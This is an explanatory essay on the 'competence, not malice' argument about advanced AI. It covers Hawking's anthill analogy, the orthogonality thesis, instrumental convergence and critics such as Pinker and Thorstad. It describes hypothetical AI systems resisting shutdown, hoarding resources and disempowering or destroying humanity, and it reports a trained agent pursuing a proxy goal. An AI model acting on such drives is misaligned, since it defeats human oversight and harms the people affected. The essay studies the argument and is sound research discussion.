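# "Competence, not malice": the argument about advanced AI and the charge that it confuses intelligence with morality

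## What the phrase means and where it comes from

"Competence, not malice" is shorthand for the argument that an advanced AI system could do enormous harm, perhaps up to human extinction, without hating anyone. On this view, it would only have to be very good at reaching goals that people do not share. The argument rests on the claim that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Defenders often suspect that doubters have mistaken intelligence for goodness, and some critics reply that the argument itself is confused about intelligence, motives and morality.

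The best-known wording comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from the public on Reddit in 2015. One question, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in full in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, came from a teacher of AI and robotics whose classes kept arriving at what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher argued that the press exaggerates, and that the real danger is the same as with any complex program nobody fully understands, which is that in some rare case it does something its programmers did not foresee. Such software, in the teacher's view, has no motives or "evil morality" and ruthlessly optimises a function that people wrote. The students had read that Hawking believed in "evil AI" and pushed back, so the teacher asked him whether the two views were compatible.

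Hawking agreed that the media often get this wrong and replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that if those goals did not match ours, we would have a problem. He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project. The teacher would not go out of their way to step on an ant, but if there is an anthill in the valley that the project will flood, "too bad for the ants". He said humanity should avoid ending up in the ants' position.

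Hawking's reply agrees with the teacher less than its friendly tone suggests. Both reject the idea of evil AI, but the teacher worried about software that goes wrong, whereas in Hawking's story the dam works as planned and the ants drown because the project succeeds. There may still be a mistake in the AI version of the story, but people made it when they gave the system its goals. Press coverage lost this distinction almost at once. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* reported a warning that computers might become so competent that they "kill us by accident". The headline of eTeknix's *Professor Stephen Hawking is Scared of AI "Incompetence"* replaced "competence" with its opposite. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking*, a summary of the session, reduced the teacher's long question to whether AI is evil, which the teacher did not believe.

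### The same idea in other hands

Nearly the same words appear on two undated web pages of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The overlap is not very surprising, because the physicist Max Tegmark, who published the transcript, is the institute's president, and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. The institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes the ant-hater, the green-energy project and the doomed anthill almost exactly as Hawking does, with "malevolence" in place of "malice" in the opening sentence. It is unclear who borrowed from whom.

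On the other page, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the institute used the idea to answer popular misconceptions. It argued that newspaper stories about murderous robots combine three worries that researchers do not have, about consciousness, evil and robots. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car felt anything. A superintelligent system would not need a robot body, because an internet connection would let it trade, persuade people and hire them. The institute called the fear of machines turning evil a "red herring" and used the anthill example again.

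The page also answers the objection that machines cannot have goals. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in a narrow sense, because the easiest way to explain its path is that it is aiming at something, and it endangers the person it is chasing whether or not it has any inner purpose. The argument needs only this narrow sense, so it does not depend on machines having feelings. But a system could also have the goal of harming people in this sense, so the argument does not show that a malicious AI is impossible. It needs only the weaker claim that an AI could do harm without malice. The institute adds in *Benefits & Risks* that most researchers see no reason to expect an AI to become intentionally benevolent or malevolent, though it cites no survey for this.

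The idea is older than Hawking's wording. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The draft, Yudkowsky (2006), opens with a warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI, and one of the errors he had in mind was reading human emotions into it. The line people remember says that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that your body is made of atoms it has other uses for. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Book Review* that Tom Chivers took the title of his book *The AI Does Not Hate You* from this line. Yudkowsky's image is a bit harsher than Hawking's anthill, because it makes humans the building material rather than something merely in the way.

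In the same year the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its builders took great care (Omohundro (2008)). At a conference in Memphis that March, in remarks he later published as a transcript (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*), he said that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not play chess while off, and it would gather resources with little regard for whom it hurt. The comparison is slightly unfortunate, because it uses a human character type to describe something that has no human character. The general claim, now called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. Hawking credited Omohundro by name with this idea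 in the Reddit session. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that his nine-year-old nephew followed the reasoning easily, while some members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout at him.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, set out the idea soberly in June 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* Russell wrote that Hollywood's theory of machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil was "just silly", and that the real problem was an AI that gets very good at achieving something other than what people really want. He traced this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we actually want. Russell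 also asked what gorillas would think now if they had accidentally created humans. This analogy fits better than the one about ants and an engineer, because the ants did not build the engineer, whereas people would build the AI and have some say in its purpose. The contrast had reached the headlines by that August, when *The Rise of Robots* (Solon, 2016) told Guardian readers to forget evil AI because the real risk was "far more insidious". Ten years later, Air Mail wrote that Russell's warnings had reached everyone from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping.

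The same line of argument continues in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025. Two of the main points in its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, are that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". The second point is stronger than anything in Hawking's answer. Most dam builders would probably move an anthill if someone asked and it cost nothing, so even a very small amount of concern could save the ants.

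### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined it similarly, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, quotes his definition and adds that he deliberately left open how anyone might build one.

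"Smarter" here means having more instrumental intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to a given end, whatever the end is. Omohundro used the same restriction in his Memphis talk. He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and he said he did not care what the goal was. By this standard, a brilliant poisoner is as intelligent as a brilliant doctor. Hawking's sentence requires this notion of intelligence, because "competence" is another word for it, though some critics think the notion is too narrow to support the argument.

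A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to a final goal. Suppose the dam builder wants electricity for its own sake. Then flooding the valley is an instrumental goal, and the death of the ants is a side effect, not a goal. A system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what the people affected want or value.

Malice is wanting harm to others for its own sake, and indifference is giving harm to others no weight, for or against, when choosing. Both differ from plain error. Suppose a driver goes through a deep puddle and soaks a man on the pavement. If she steered into the puddle in order to soak him, she acted out of malice. If she saw the puddle and the man but drove straight on because she was late for work and gave no thought to soaking him, she was indifferent. If she never saw him, she made an error.

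A driver might splash a man through error, indifference or malice. The three cases look the same from the pavement, and the man gets equally wet in each. If warned that someone was standing there, the driver who made an error would slow down, but the indifferent driver already knew and would keep going. If the man weren't there, the malicious driver would have no reason to aim for the puddle. The indifferent driver would still go through it, because her reasons for doing so never involved him.

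Hawking's engineer is like the indifferent driver, so "by accident" was a poor summary of what Hawking said. The difference between error and indifference also affects what one might do about the problem. More information corrects an error, but it doesn't make an indifferent system care about people. A more capable system that was indifferent to people would presumably just know more about the people it was disregarding.

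### What the phrase leaves out

The phrase is about the AI system's motives. It does not deny that malicious people could use AI to do terrible things. Wiener, whom Russell quotes on the purposes we put into machines, also thought that the danger to society comes "from what man makes of" the machine. That remark, which the introduction to an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes with approval, is consistent with the one Russell quotes.

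Hawking plainly thought that human motives were important too. In the same Reddit session, he said that most people could end up miserably poor if the owners of the machines lobby successfully against sharing the wealth. His last writing on the subject repeats the competence line and the anthill analogy. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) includes both, along with his call to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons before it starts.

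The Future of Life Institute was less careful about this. *Benefits & Risks* describes two ways AI might become dangerous. In one, people program it to do something devastating, as with autonomous weapons that fall into the hands of "the wrong person". In the other, people give it a beneficial task and it finds a destructive way to carry it out, as when you tell an obedient car to get you to the airport as fast as possible and you arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The institute then concludes that "these examples" show the concern to be competence and not malevolence. The car example supports that conclusion, but the weapons example involves a competent machine with a malevolent owner.

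The word "aligned" can hide the same gap. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be one person, an institution or all of humanity. By that definition, an AI that faithfully serves a murderer is aligned with him, though badly misaligned with his victims. The competence argument is mainly about a different case, a system whose goals nobody would endorse, not even the people who built it.

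### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky set out his case as a series of numbered statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) responded to each. He readily agreed with part of the first, that AIs are not "automatically nice", but complained that the rest of it was too full of jargon to judge. Someone can evidently accept part of the argument without being persuaded by the whole, so it helps to consider the parts separately.

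1. People build a very capable system, a superintelligence or something close to one. This is a forecast, and the argument is conditional on it. Hawking himself said that researchers have no consensus on how long it will take, and that nobody should trust a person who claims to know.

2. The system's capability does not fix its goals. Philosophers call the general version the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is a claim about what is possible.

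3. The system's goals differ from ours in ways that matter. Step 2 does not establish this. That a superintelligence could want almost anything is compatible with its builders getting it to want the right thing, which the Future of Life Institute calls "strikingly difficult" and which Russell, in 2016, thought feasible but not easy.

4. By pursuing those goals well, the system harms us. A difference in goals is not sufficient for this, since a stamp collector and a birdwatcher can live next door to each other for decades. The two sides have to need some of the same things, as the ants and the engineer both needed the valley, and the system has to be capable enough to get its way.

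## The claim that intelligence leaves goals open

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the second step of the argument the orthogonality thesis and gave it its usual wording. He asked readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, the two axes being orthogonal, or at right angles. He claimed that possible agents can vary freely along both axes, so nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. By "intelligence" he meant roughly instrumental intelligence.

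His examples are extreme. An AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or of calculating the decimal places of pi forever, or of making as many paperclips as possible in all the space it could ever reach. The paperclip machine became the stock example, probably because it so clearly has no grudge or ideology. According to the thesis, it could still be brilliant at physics, logistics and persuasion, and use all of those skills to make paperclips.

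Bostrom thought the claim that intelligence leaves goals open sounds absurd only because we have met so few kinds of mind. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look nearly identical side by side, even though the two seem to have almost nothing in common. Even an alien would presumably be a product of evolution and might well care about food, injury or its young, but a designed mind need not care about any of these. That is a good reason to distrust our intuition that such a mind is absurd, although it could still be impossible for some other reason.

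The words "more or less" in the thesis cover some exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal. To have a goal, an agent must also connect it to the way it makes decisions, which takes some processing power. And an intelligent agent that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, and goals so complex that describing them would take five planets' worth of material. These exceptions don't rule out dangerous goals such as "make paperclips", which is short and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

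### Goals in the formula for rational choice

Much of the thesis's appeal comes from a picture of decision-making that economists and philosophers already had. Its basic rule, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the agent picks the act a that maximises

Σₛ P(s|a) × U(s)

Here s is a possible outcome, P(s|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent performs act a, and U(s) is how much the agent values it. For each act, you multiply the value of every outcome by its probability and add up the results.

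Suppose two machines each run a dam and must decide whether to fill the reservoir to the brim. Filling it produces extra electricity, which both machines value at 1, but brings a 10% risk of drowning a village. Leaving it half full produces no extra electricity and no flood, so both value that option at 0. Machine A gives the drowned village a value of 0, and machine B gives it −100. Filling the reservoir is therefore worth 1 to A and 1 − (0.1 × 100), or −9, to B. So A fills the reservoir and B does not, although they agree about every fact.

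Suppose both machines get better at forecasting. If B learns that the true risk is only one in a thousand, filling the reservoir becomes worth 0.9, so B now fills it. If B learns that the flood is certain, the figure drops to −99. For A the figure is always 1, so even predicting the flood to the minute wouldn't change what A does. Making A better at search doesn't help the village either. Suppose both machines know that the flood is certain and find that a spillway would prevent it, with a loss of 0.01 in electricity. B builds the spillway, but A doesn't, because it values filling the reservoir at 0.99 with the spillway and 1 without it.

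A is indifferent because its U has a zero where a decent person would put a large negative number. A malicious machine would have a positive number there. A machine with even −0.02 there would build the spillway, because building it would score 0.99 and not building it would score 0.98. Similarly, a little concern could have saved the ants in Hawking's example.

In this picture, better prediction improves P and better search improves the choice of a, but neither changes U. This doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because using the formula already assumes that U comes from somewhere else. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* describes P as representing an agent's beliefs and U as representing its basic desires, and the theory takes both as inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which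 desires are appropriate. The theory therefore gives no reason to reject the view that a really intelligent agent would come to have appropriate desires.

The formula also assumes that the agent has a separate U. Armstrong pointed out that if programmers give an AI an explicit utility function, the thesis is trivially true, because they could swap in another one. But neural networks and people don't come with such a part. Even if an observer can describe a network's behaviour as if it were maximising something, an engineer may not be able to replace that goal on its own. Training adjusts one set of weights, and the same adjustment can change both what the network is good at and what it aims at.

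Current machine learning comes fairly close to allowing a free choice of U. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward function that its developers specify. He argues that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function. Even a large, sophisticated model can learn to pursue something as simple as a video-game score, although a system learns little if rewards come too rarely. Dung leaves open whether every reward function could produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some can, ability constrains goals to some extent.

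### Hume's view, and doing without it

The division between P and U is older than decision theory. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Believing that it is raining won't make you take an umbrella unless you want to stay dry. Hume concluded that even a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger need not be reasoning badly. If Hume was right, this answers the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is good and that this discovery alone would make it want to do it, contrary to the orthogonality thesis.

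Many philosophers think Hume was wrong that beliefs alone cannot motivate, so Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could still be true. First, even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them. Second, even an extremely intelligent agent might not acquire those beliefs. Third, someone could build a system in which nothing works like a human belief or desire, but which still steers the world very effectively towards some goal.

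The overriding desire is the most convincing of these, because people act against their own moral beliefs every day. It is harder to accept that the system might never acquire the relevant beliefs, since it would be odd if ethics were the one subject a superintelligence could not learn. Dung grants that it might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent ethics papers, but he denies that it would have to care. The alien system is hard to say much about, because its main feature is that our concepts don't fit it.

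In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page he edited with others, Yudkowsky relies only on a weaker version of Hume's claim, that we can work out plain facts without first settling what is better or worse. One such fact is how many paperclips a plan would produce. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, people would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to harvest food and eat. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer the same questions at least as well.

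This is an argument for what he calls the strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that at least one possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be defective, inefficient or unaware of anything, and that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. An impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, remains impossible however much the aliens offer to pay.

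Someone might object that a person whom the aliens pay to make paperclips knows that paperclips don't matter in themselves. A machine might be able to go on wanting them only by failing to notice how pointless they are. If that failure also made it worse at thinking about other things, the strong form would be false. Yudkowsky's evidence against such a failure is mathematical work on idealised agents that can reason about and modify themselves, in which the designer can choose any utility function. He acknowledges that these agents need absurd amounts of computing power, but sees no reason why only the benevolent ones would have practical counterparts.

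### Irrational without being unintelligent

One might still object that wanting nothing but paperclips is irrational, and that an irrational machine can't be superintelligent. Bostrom answered with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most of us do, except those that fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would, but when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

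Parfit considered this preference irrational, and it is hard to disagree. Yet the man has made no mistake about the facts, since he knows exactly how much Tuesday will hurt. He may also be good at getting what he wants. If his dentist offers him a Wednesday appointment with an anaesthetic or a Tuesday one without, he will choose Tuesday, and if the Tuesdays are full, he may skilfully persuade the receptionist to fit him in.

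Bostrom didn't need to decide whether Parfit was right, because the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in this richer sense. He treated morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational agent who grasps them, a machine could lack whatever faculty that requires and still be superb at planning. He argued that to predict what a machine will do to us, we most need to know how well it plans. Yudkowsky says more bluntly that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, it makes no practical difference whether we agree to call it intelligent.

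This defence protects the thesis by using "intelligence" in a narrow sense. But general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals, and we cannot tell from the thesis alone whether a system with that ability would keep the goals it started with.

### Armstrong's direct arguments

Armstrong set aside the philosophy of motivation. He regarded the question as mainly an empirical one about what goals people could build into an AI, and tried to show directly that the range is very wide.

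He began with AIXI, a mathematical recipe for the agent that is, in theory, the best possible at collecting reward. No real computer could run it, but it works with any reward signal you plug in. Now imagine that an agent like this has some goal G and sets out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If it succeeds, the resulting machine is possible, and it doesn't matter that the designer is not. So anyone who denies the thesis, Armstrong argued, must believe that for some goal G all of the following are true:

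- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to make one.
- A human society that was desperate to make one would fail too, even with a million years to work on it.
- A well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so, and neither could any alien society.
- No course of reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent with goal G.

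Armstrong called these "extraordinarily strong claims", though he admitted that all the others follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. The illustrations are still effective, because it is very hard to believe that a rich society threatened with destruction could not, in a million years, build a machine that was good at making paperclips.

For AIs of about human ability, Armstrong argued from the variety of human goals. There have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who enjoyed public executions, and if people can build human-level AI at all, they can presumably build one with any goal that some human being has had. To widen the range further, he noted that a person threatened with a gun will work hard at almost any task without becoming any less intelligent. A programmer could build a similar arrangement into one machine, with a simple routine that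 measures progress towards a goal G and punishes a capable planner for falling short. The machine as a whole would then pursue G.

Armstrong thought the thesis looked most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because people would have to reach it through some process, perhaps a series of self-improvements, that might not allow every goal. But he found it very unlikely that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who wanted some other goal, and who suspected that their creation would drift away from it, would do everything they could to prevent the drift. He also quoted an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

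His best argument is about an Oracle, his term for a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including the consequences of a decision. If an Oracle were connected to an ordinary human-level AI with goal G, that AI could ask what each available action would lead to and pick the one that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligent system with goal G. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of actions, so someone who denies the thesis has to explain why this ability would disappear as soon as anyone used it for the wrong goal.

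Some of Armstrong's other arguments prove less. He imagined a committee of human-level AIs devoted to G that supervises a superintelligence, and he claimed that anyone who denies that intelligence leaves goals open must think the superintelligence could always trick the committee. But the committee might extract useful advice from an entirely benevolent superintelligence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about several items on his list. Those arguments show that bad people could misuse a good superintelligence, which is worrying, but not that a superintelligence could itself have bad goals.

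Armstrong was careful about how much he claimed to have shown. In an earlier draft, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that if humans can build human-level AIs, "we can build them with any goal". He narrowed this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" in the published abstract, and he conceded in the paper that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents people could really build, though he thought they made it more likely.

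### Three claims under one name

People use "the orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent agent with bad goals could exist. The independence claim is that intelligence and good goals are uncorrelated, so you can't infer anything about an agent's goals from how intelligent it is. The likelihood claim is that the training people actually do will probably produce bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some people who worry about AI of arguing for the possibility claim and then behaving as if they had established one of the others.

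The name encourages this, because many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In the essay's informal poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people answered that there is no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both samples are tiny, and a comment under the second poll may have steered people away from the stronger answer, so the polls show little more than that the confusion exists. The essay also cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who said of the AI in the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* that "almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims".

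One quick argument from the independence claim to near-certain doom treats an AI's goals as a random draw, but engineers don't pick goals at random. The argument is that the space of possible goals is vast and only a sliver of it is compatible with human survival, so if intelligence is no guide to goals, a superintelligence's goals will almost certainly fall outside that sliver. One commenter on the essay borrowed an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that people could in principle give cars any goals, but this has almost no bearing on what cars will actually do. Bostrom did not think every goal was equally likely either. He wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. According to the essay, that amounts to predicting a relationship between being an AI and having a certain kind of goal, though not a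 reassuring one.

The independence claim is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger. Even if intelligence and good goals were completely uncorrelated, we would be safe if developers were good at choosing goals and getting them into the machine. A strong correlation would still allow exceptions, and the one system that mattered could be one of them. Forecasting danger requires something close to the likelihood claim, whose truth depends on how people build AI.

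Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments barely address this. Bostrom stated in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects humans. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists ways in which good goals might turn out to be common. Human-compatible goals might be about as easy to instil as any others, and nearly every developer would want them. Or a system might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The essay doesn't claim that these are likely, but it fairly objects to dismissing them just because a paperclip machine is conceivable.

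*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, fully accepts the possibility claim but disputes that a petty goal would survive in practice. A paperclip machine would have to keep translating between its improving picture of physics and the vague human notion of a paperclip, while competing with rivals that directly value becoming more capable. The post predicts that the rivals would tend to win. The argument is speculative, and the post grants that a machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once and could then shut out its rivals. Even if the prediction is correct, it offers people no protection, since a machine that wants ever more intelligence may care as little about us as one that wants paperclips.

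Evidence about training is more useful here, but it is difficult to interpret. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that people have proposed very different accounts of what trained systems will pursue, from reward itself to an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The argument for each is that a system with that motivation would behave in ways that training reinforces. We therefore can't tell from good behaviour in training which motivation produced it.

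How bad the goals are also matters. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) observes that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned on common definitions. To threaten humanity, a system would need a much larger defect, such as giving far too little weight to whether humans lose control of their future. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that such cases tell us much about far more capable systems, because many of the cases involve very simple systems. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused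 and gave sensible moral reasons.

The reply is evidence against the old worry that a machine would take a badly worded instruction too literally, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's goals. Dung's superintelligence, which writes good ethics papers but whose only goal is to make paperclips, would have answered the question just as well.

### What defenders claim for the thesis

Defenders can accept nearly all of this criticism, because they say they only meant the thesis to remove a false assurance. Armstrong began his draft by saying he was targeting the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who believe this to give arguments for it. In the published version, he told AI designers that the thesis is relevant to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence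 does not guarantee good goals. On his page, Yudkowsky uses the thesis to support two modest conclusions: that a nice AI can be built, and that if you try and fail, the AI will not "automatically decide to be nice instead".

One commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objected that nobody sane ever thought a badly behaved AI was logically impossible, so there was no false assurance to remove. This isn't quite right, because Armstrong cited the researcher András Kornai, who took seriously a philosophical argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents, and Mark Waser, who held that AIs with certain mild constraints would tend towards a particular morality. But the objection has some force, since Bryan Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and still remained a sceptic.

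Most people who find the idea of a very intelligent machine reassuring probably believe something looser, that cleverer beings tend to behave better and so a superintelligence would probably be all right. The possibility claim shows that good behaviour isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't refute this looser belief, just as one violent professor wouldn't refute the idea that educated people are less violent on average. To show that good behaviour is less likely than these people think, a defender of the argument needs evidence about how intelligence and behaviour are related, or about what training produces.

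Dung thinks the thesis is probably true of systems created through reinforcement learning, but he says it does not establish how hard it is to give an AI good goals. He concludes that the risk of catastrophe is significant if superintelligence is likely to arrive and giving it harmless goals proves very difficult. He calls both "strong assumptions".

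## How a competent system could do harm without hostility

A system whose goals nobody shares might still never hurt anyone. Whether it does depends on which plans it can find and how it scores them. Suppose a factory uses a planning system that scores each plan like this:

score = output − w × harm

Here w is the weight the system gives to harm. This version simplifies the choice formula by assuming that the system knows exactly what each plan will lead to. A caring system has a w well above zero, an indifferent one has w = 0, and a malicious one has a w below zero. The table shows how each system scores four invented plans.

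| Plan | Output | Harm | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 140 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 220 |
| D | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A weak planner that finds only A and B will pick B, whatever its value of w, because B produces more and neither plan does harm. Even a malicious planner hurts nobody at this stage, because it hasn't found a harmful plan.

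A stronger planner also finds C. If it is indifferent to harm, it chooses C over B because C's output is 140 and B's is 100, and C's 80 units of harm don't affect the choice. A malicious planner also chooses C. So does a planner that gives harm a weight (w) of 0.4, because C still scores 108 against B's 100. The cut-off is a w of 0.5, which is C's extra output (40) divided by its extra harm (80). Any planner with a lower w chooses C, so a system can care about people to some degree and still choose the plan that harms them.

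So far the example supports Hawking, since the weak indifferent planner did no damage and the strong one did a lot. But suppose an even stronger planner finds D, which produces 150 and harms nobody. The indifferent planner now picks D and becomes harmless again, although it cares no more about people than before. The malicious planner in the last column still picks C.

Competence is dangerous only if the plans that score best tend to be harmful. The definition of intelligence doesn't settle whether they do. Engineers sometimes find a better-scoring plan that does harm, such as a cheaper process that poisons a river, and sometimes one that doesn't, such as a light bulb that gives the same light for a fraction of the power. Defenders of the argument cite instrumental convergence as the reason to expect harmful plans.

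### Why different goals might call for the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expected these systems to try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. His definition makes the claim easier to defend than it sounds, because it allows that a carefully designed system might have none of these tendencies.

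Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. He pointed out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet filing makes sense for people with all sorts of aims because it avoids trouble that would interfere with those aims.

Bostrom's own version starts with the claim that having certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Later critics mostly attacked this inference.

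Survival is the simplest case. An agent that wants something to happen next year can usually do more about it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers gave it no wish to live. The reason is weaker for software that can copy itself, since losing one copy may not set back the goal. Bostrom thought such software would have more reason to keep its goals intact than to survive, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals intact.

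The agent would come into conflict with people over resources. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) is mostly critical of the argument but illustrates this step well. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, both can get what they want, because everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably in conflict.

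Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would not stop acquiring resources just because its goal was modest. Even a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine never has a reason to stop if it can get more resources without giving anything up and has nothing better to do. Similarly, a machine whose goal concerned only its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build computers and defences for that planet.

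People would be both a resource and a threat to the machine, because they are made of usable matter and might try to switch it off. Bostrom accepted that a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi might treat people well while cooperation produced the most digits. But he wrote that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity. In terms of the table, the machine picks B until C comes within reach, with no change in its goal or its attitude to people.

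Bostrom's claim is narrower than many popular versions of it. An agent without technology that makes resources easy to acquire may find that acquiring them isn't worth the effort, and one that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken everything. He admitted that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence would reason if it thought it might have powerful rivals. His strongest conclusion, about the pursuit of unlimited resources, applies to an agent that is already dominant.

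### The charge of projecting a wish to dominate

Steven Pinker thinks the fear of AI takeover starts from a mistake about intelligence. In 2015 he wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He found it telling that so few prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or dominate civilisation. Torres (2017) quotes and attacks this passage in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*.

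Steven Pinker developed the objection in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. The first fallacy, he wrote, is "a confusion of intelligence with motivation". He argued that human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because it evolved by natural selection, a competitive process. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

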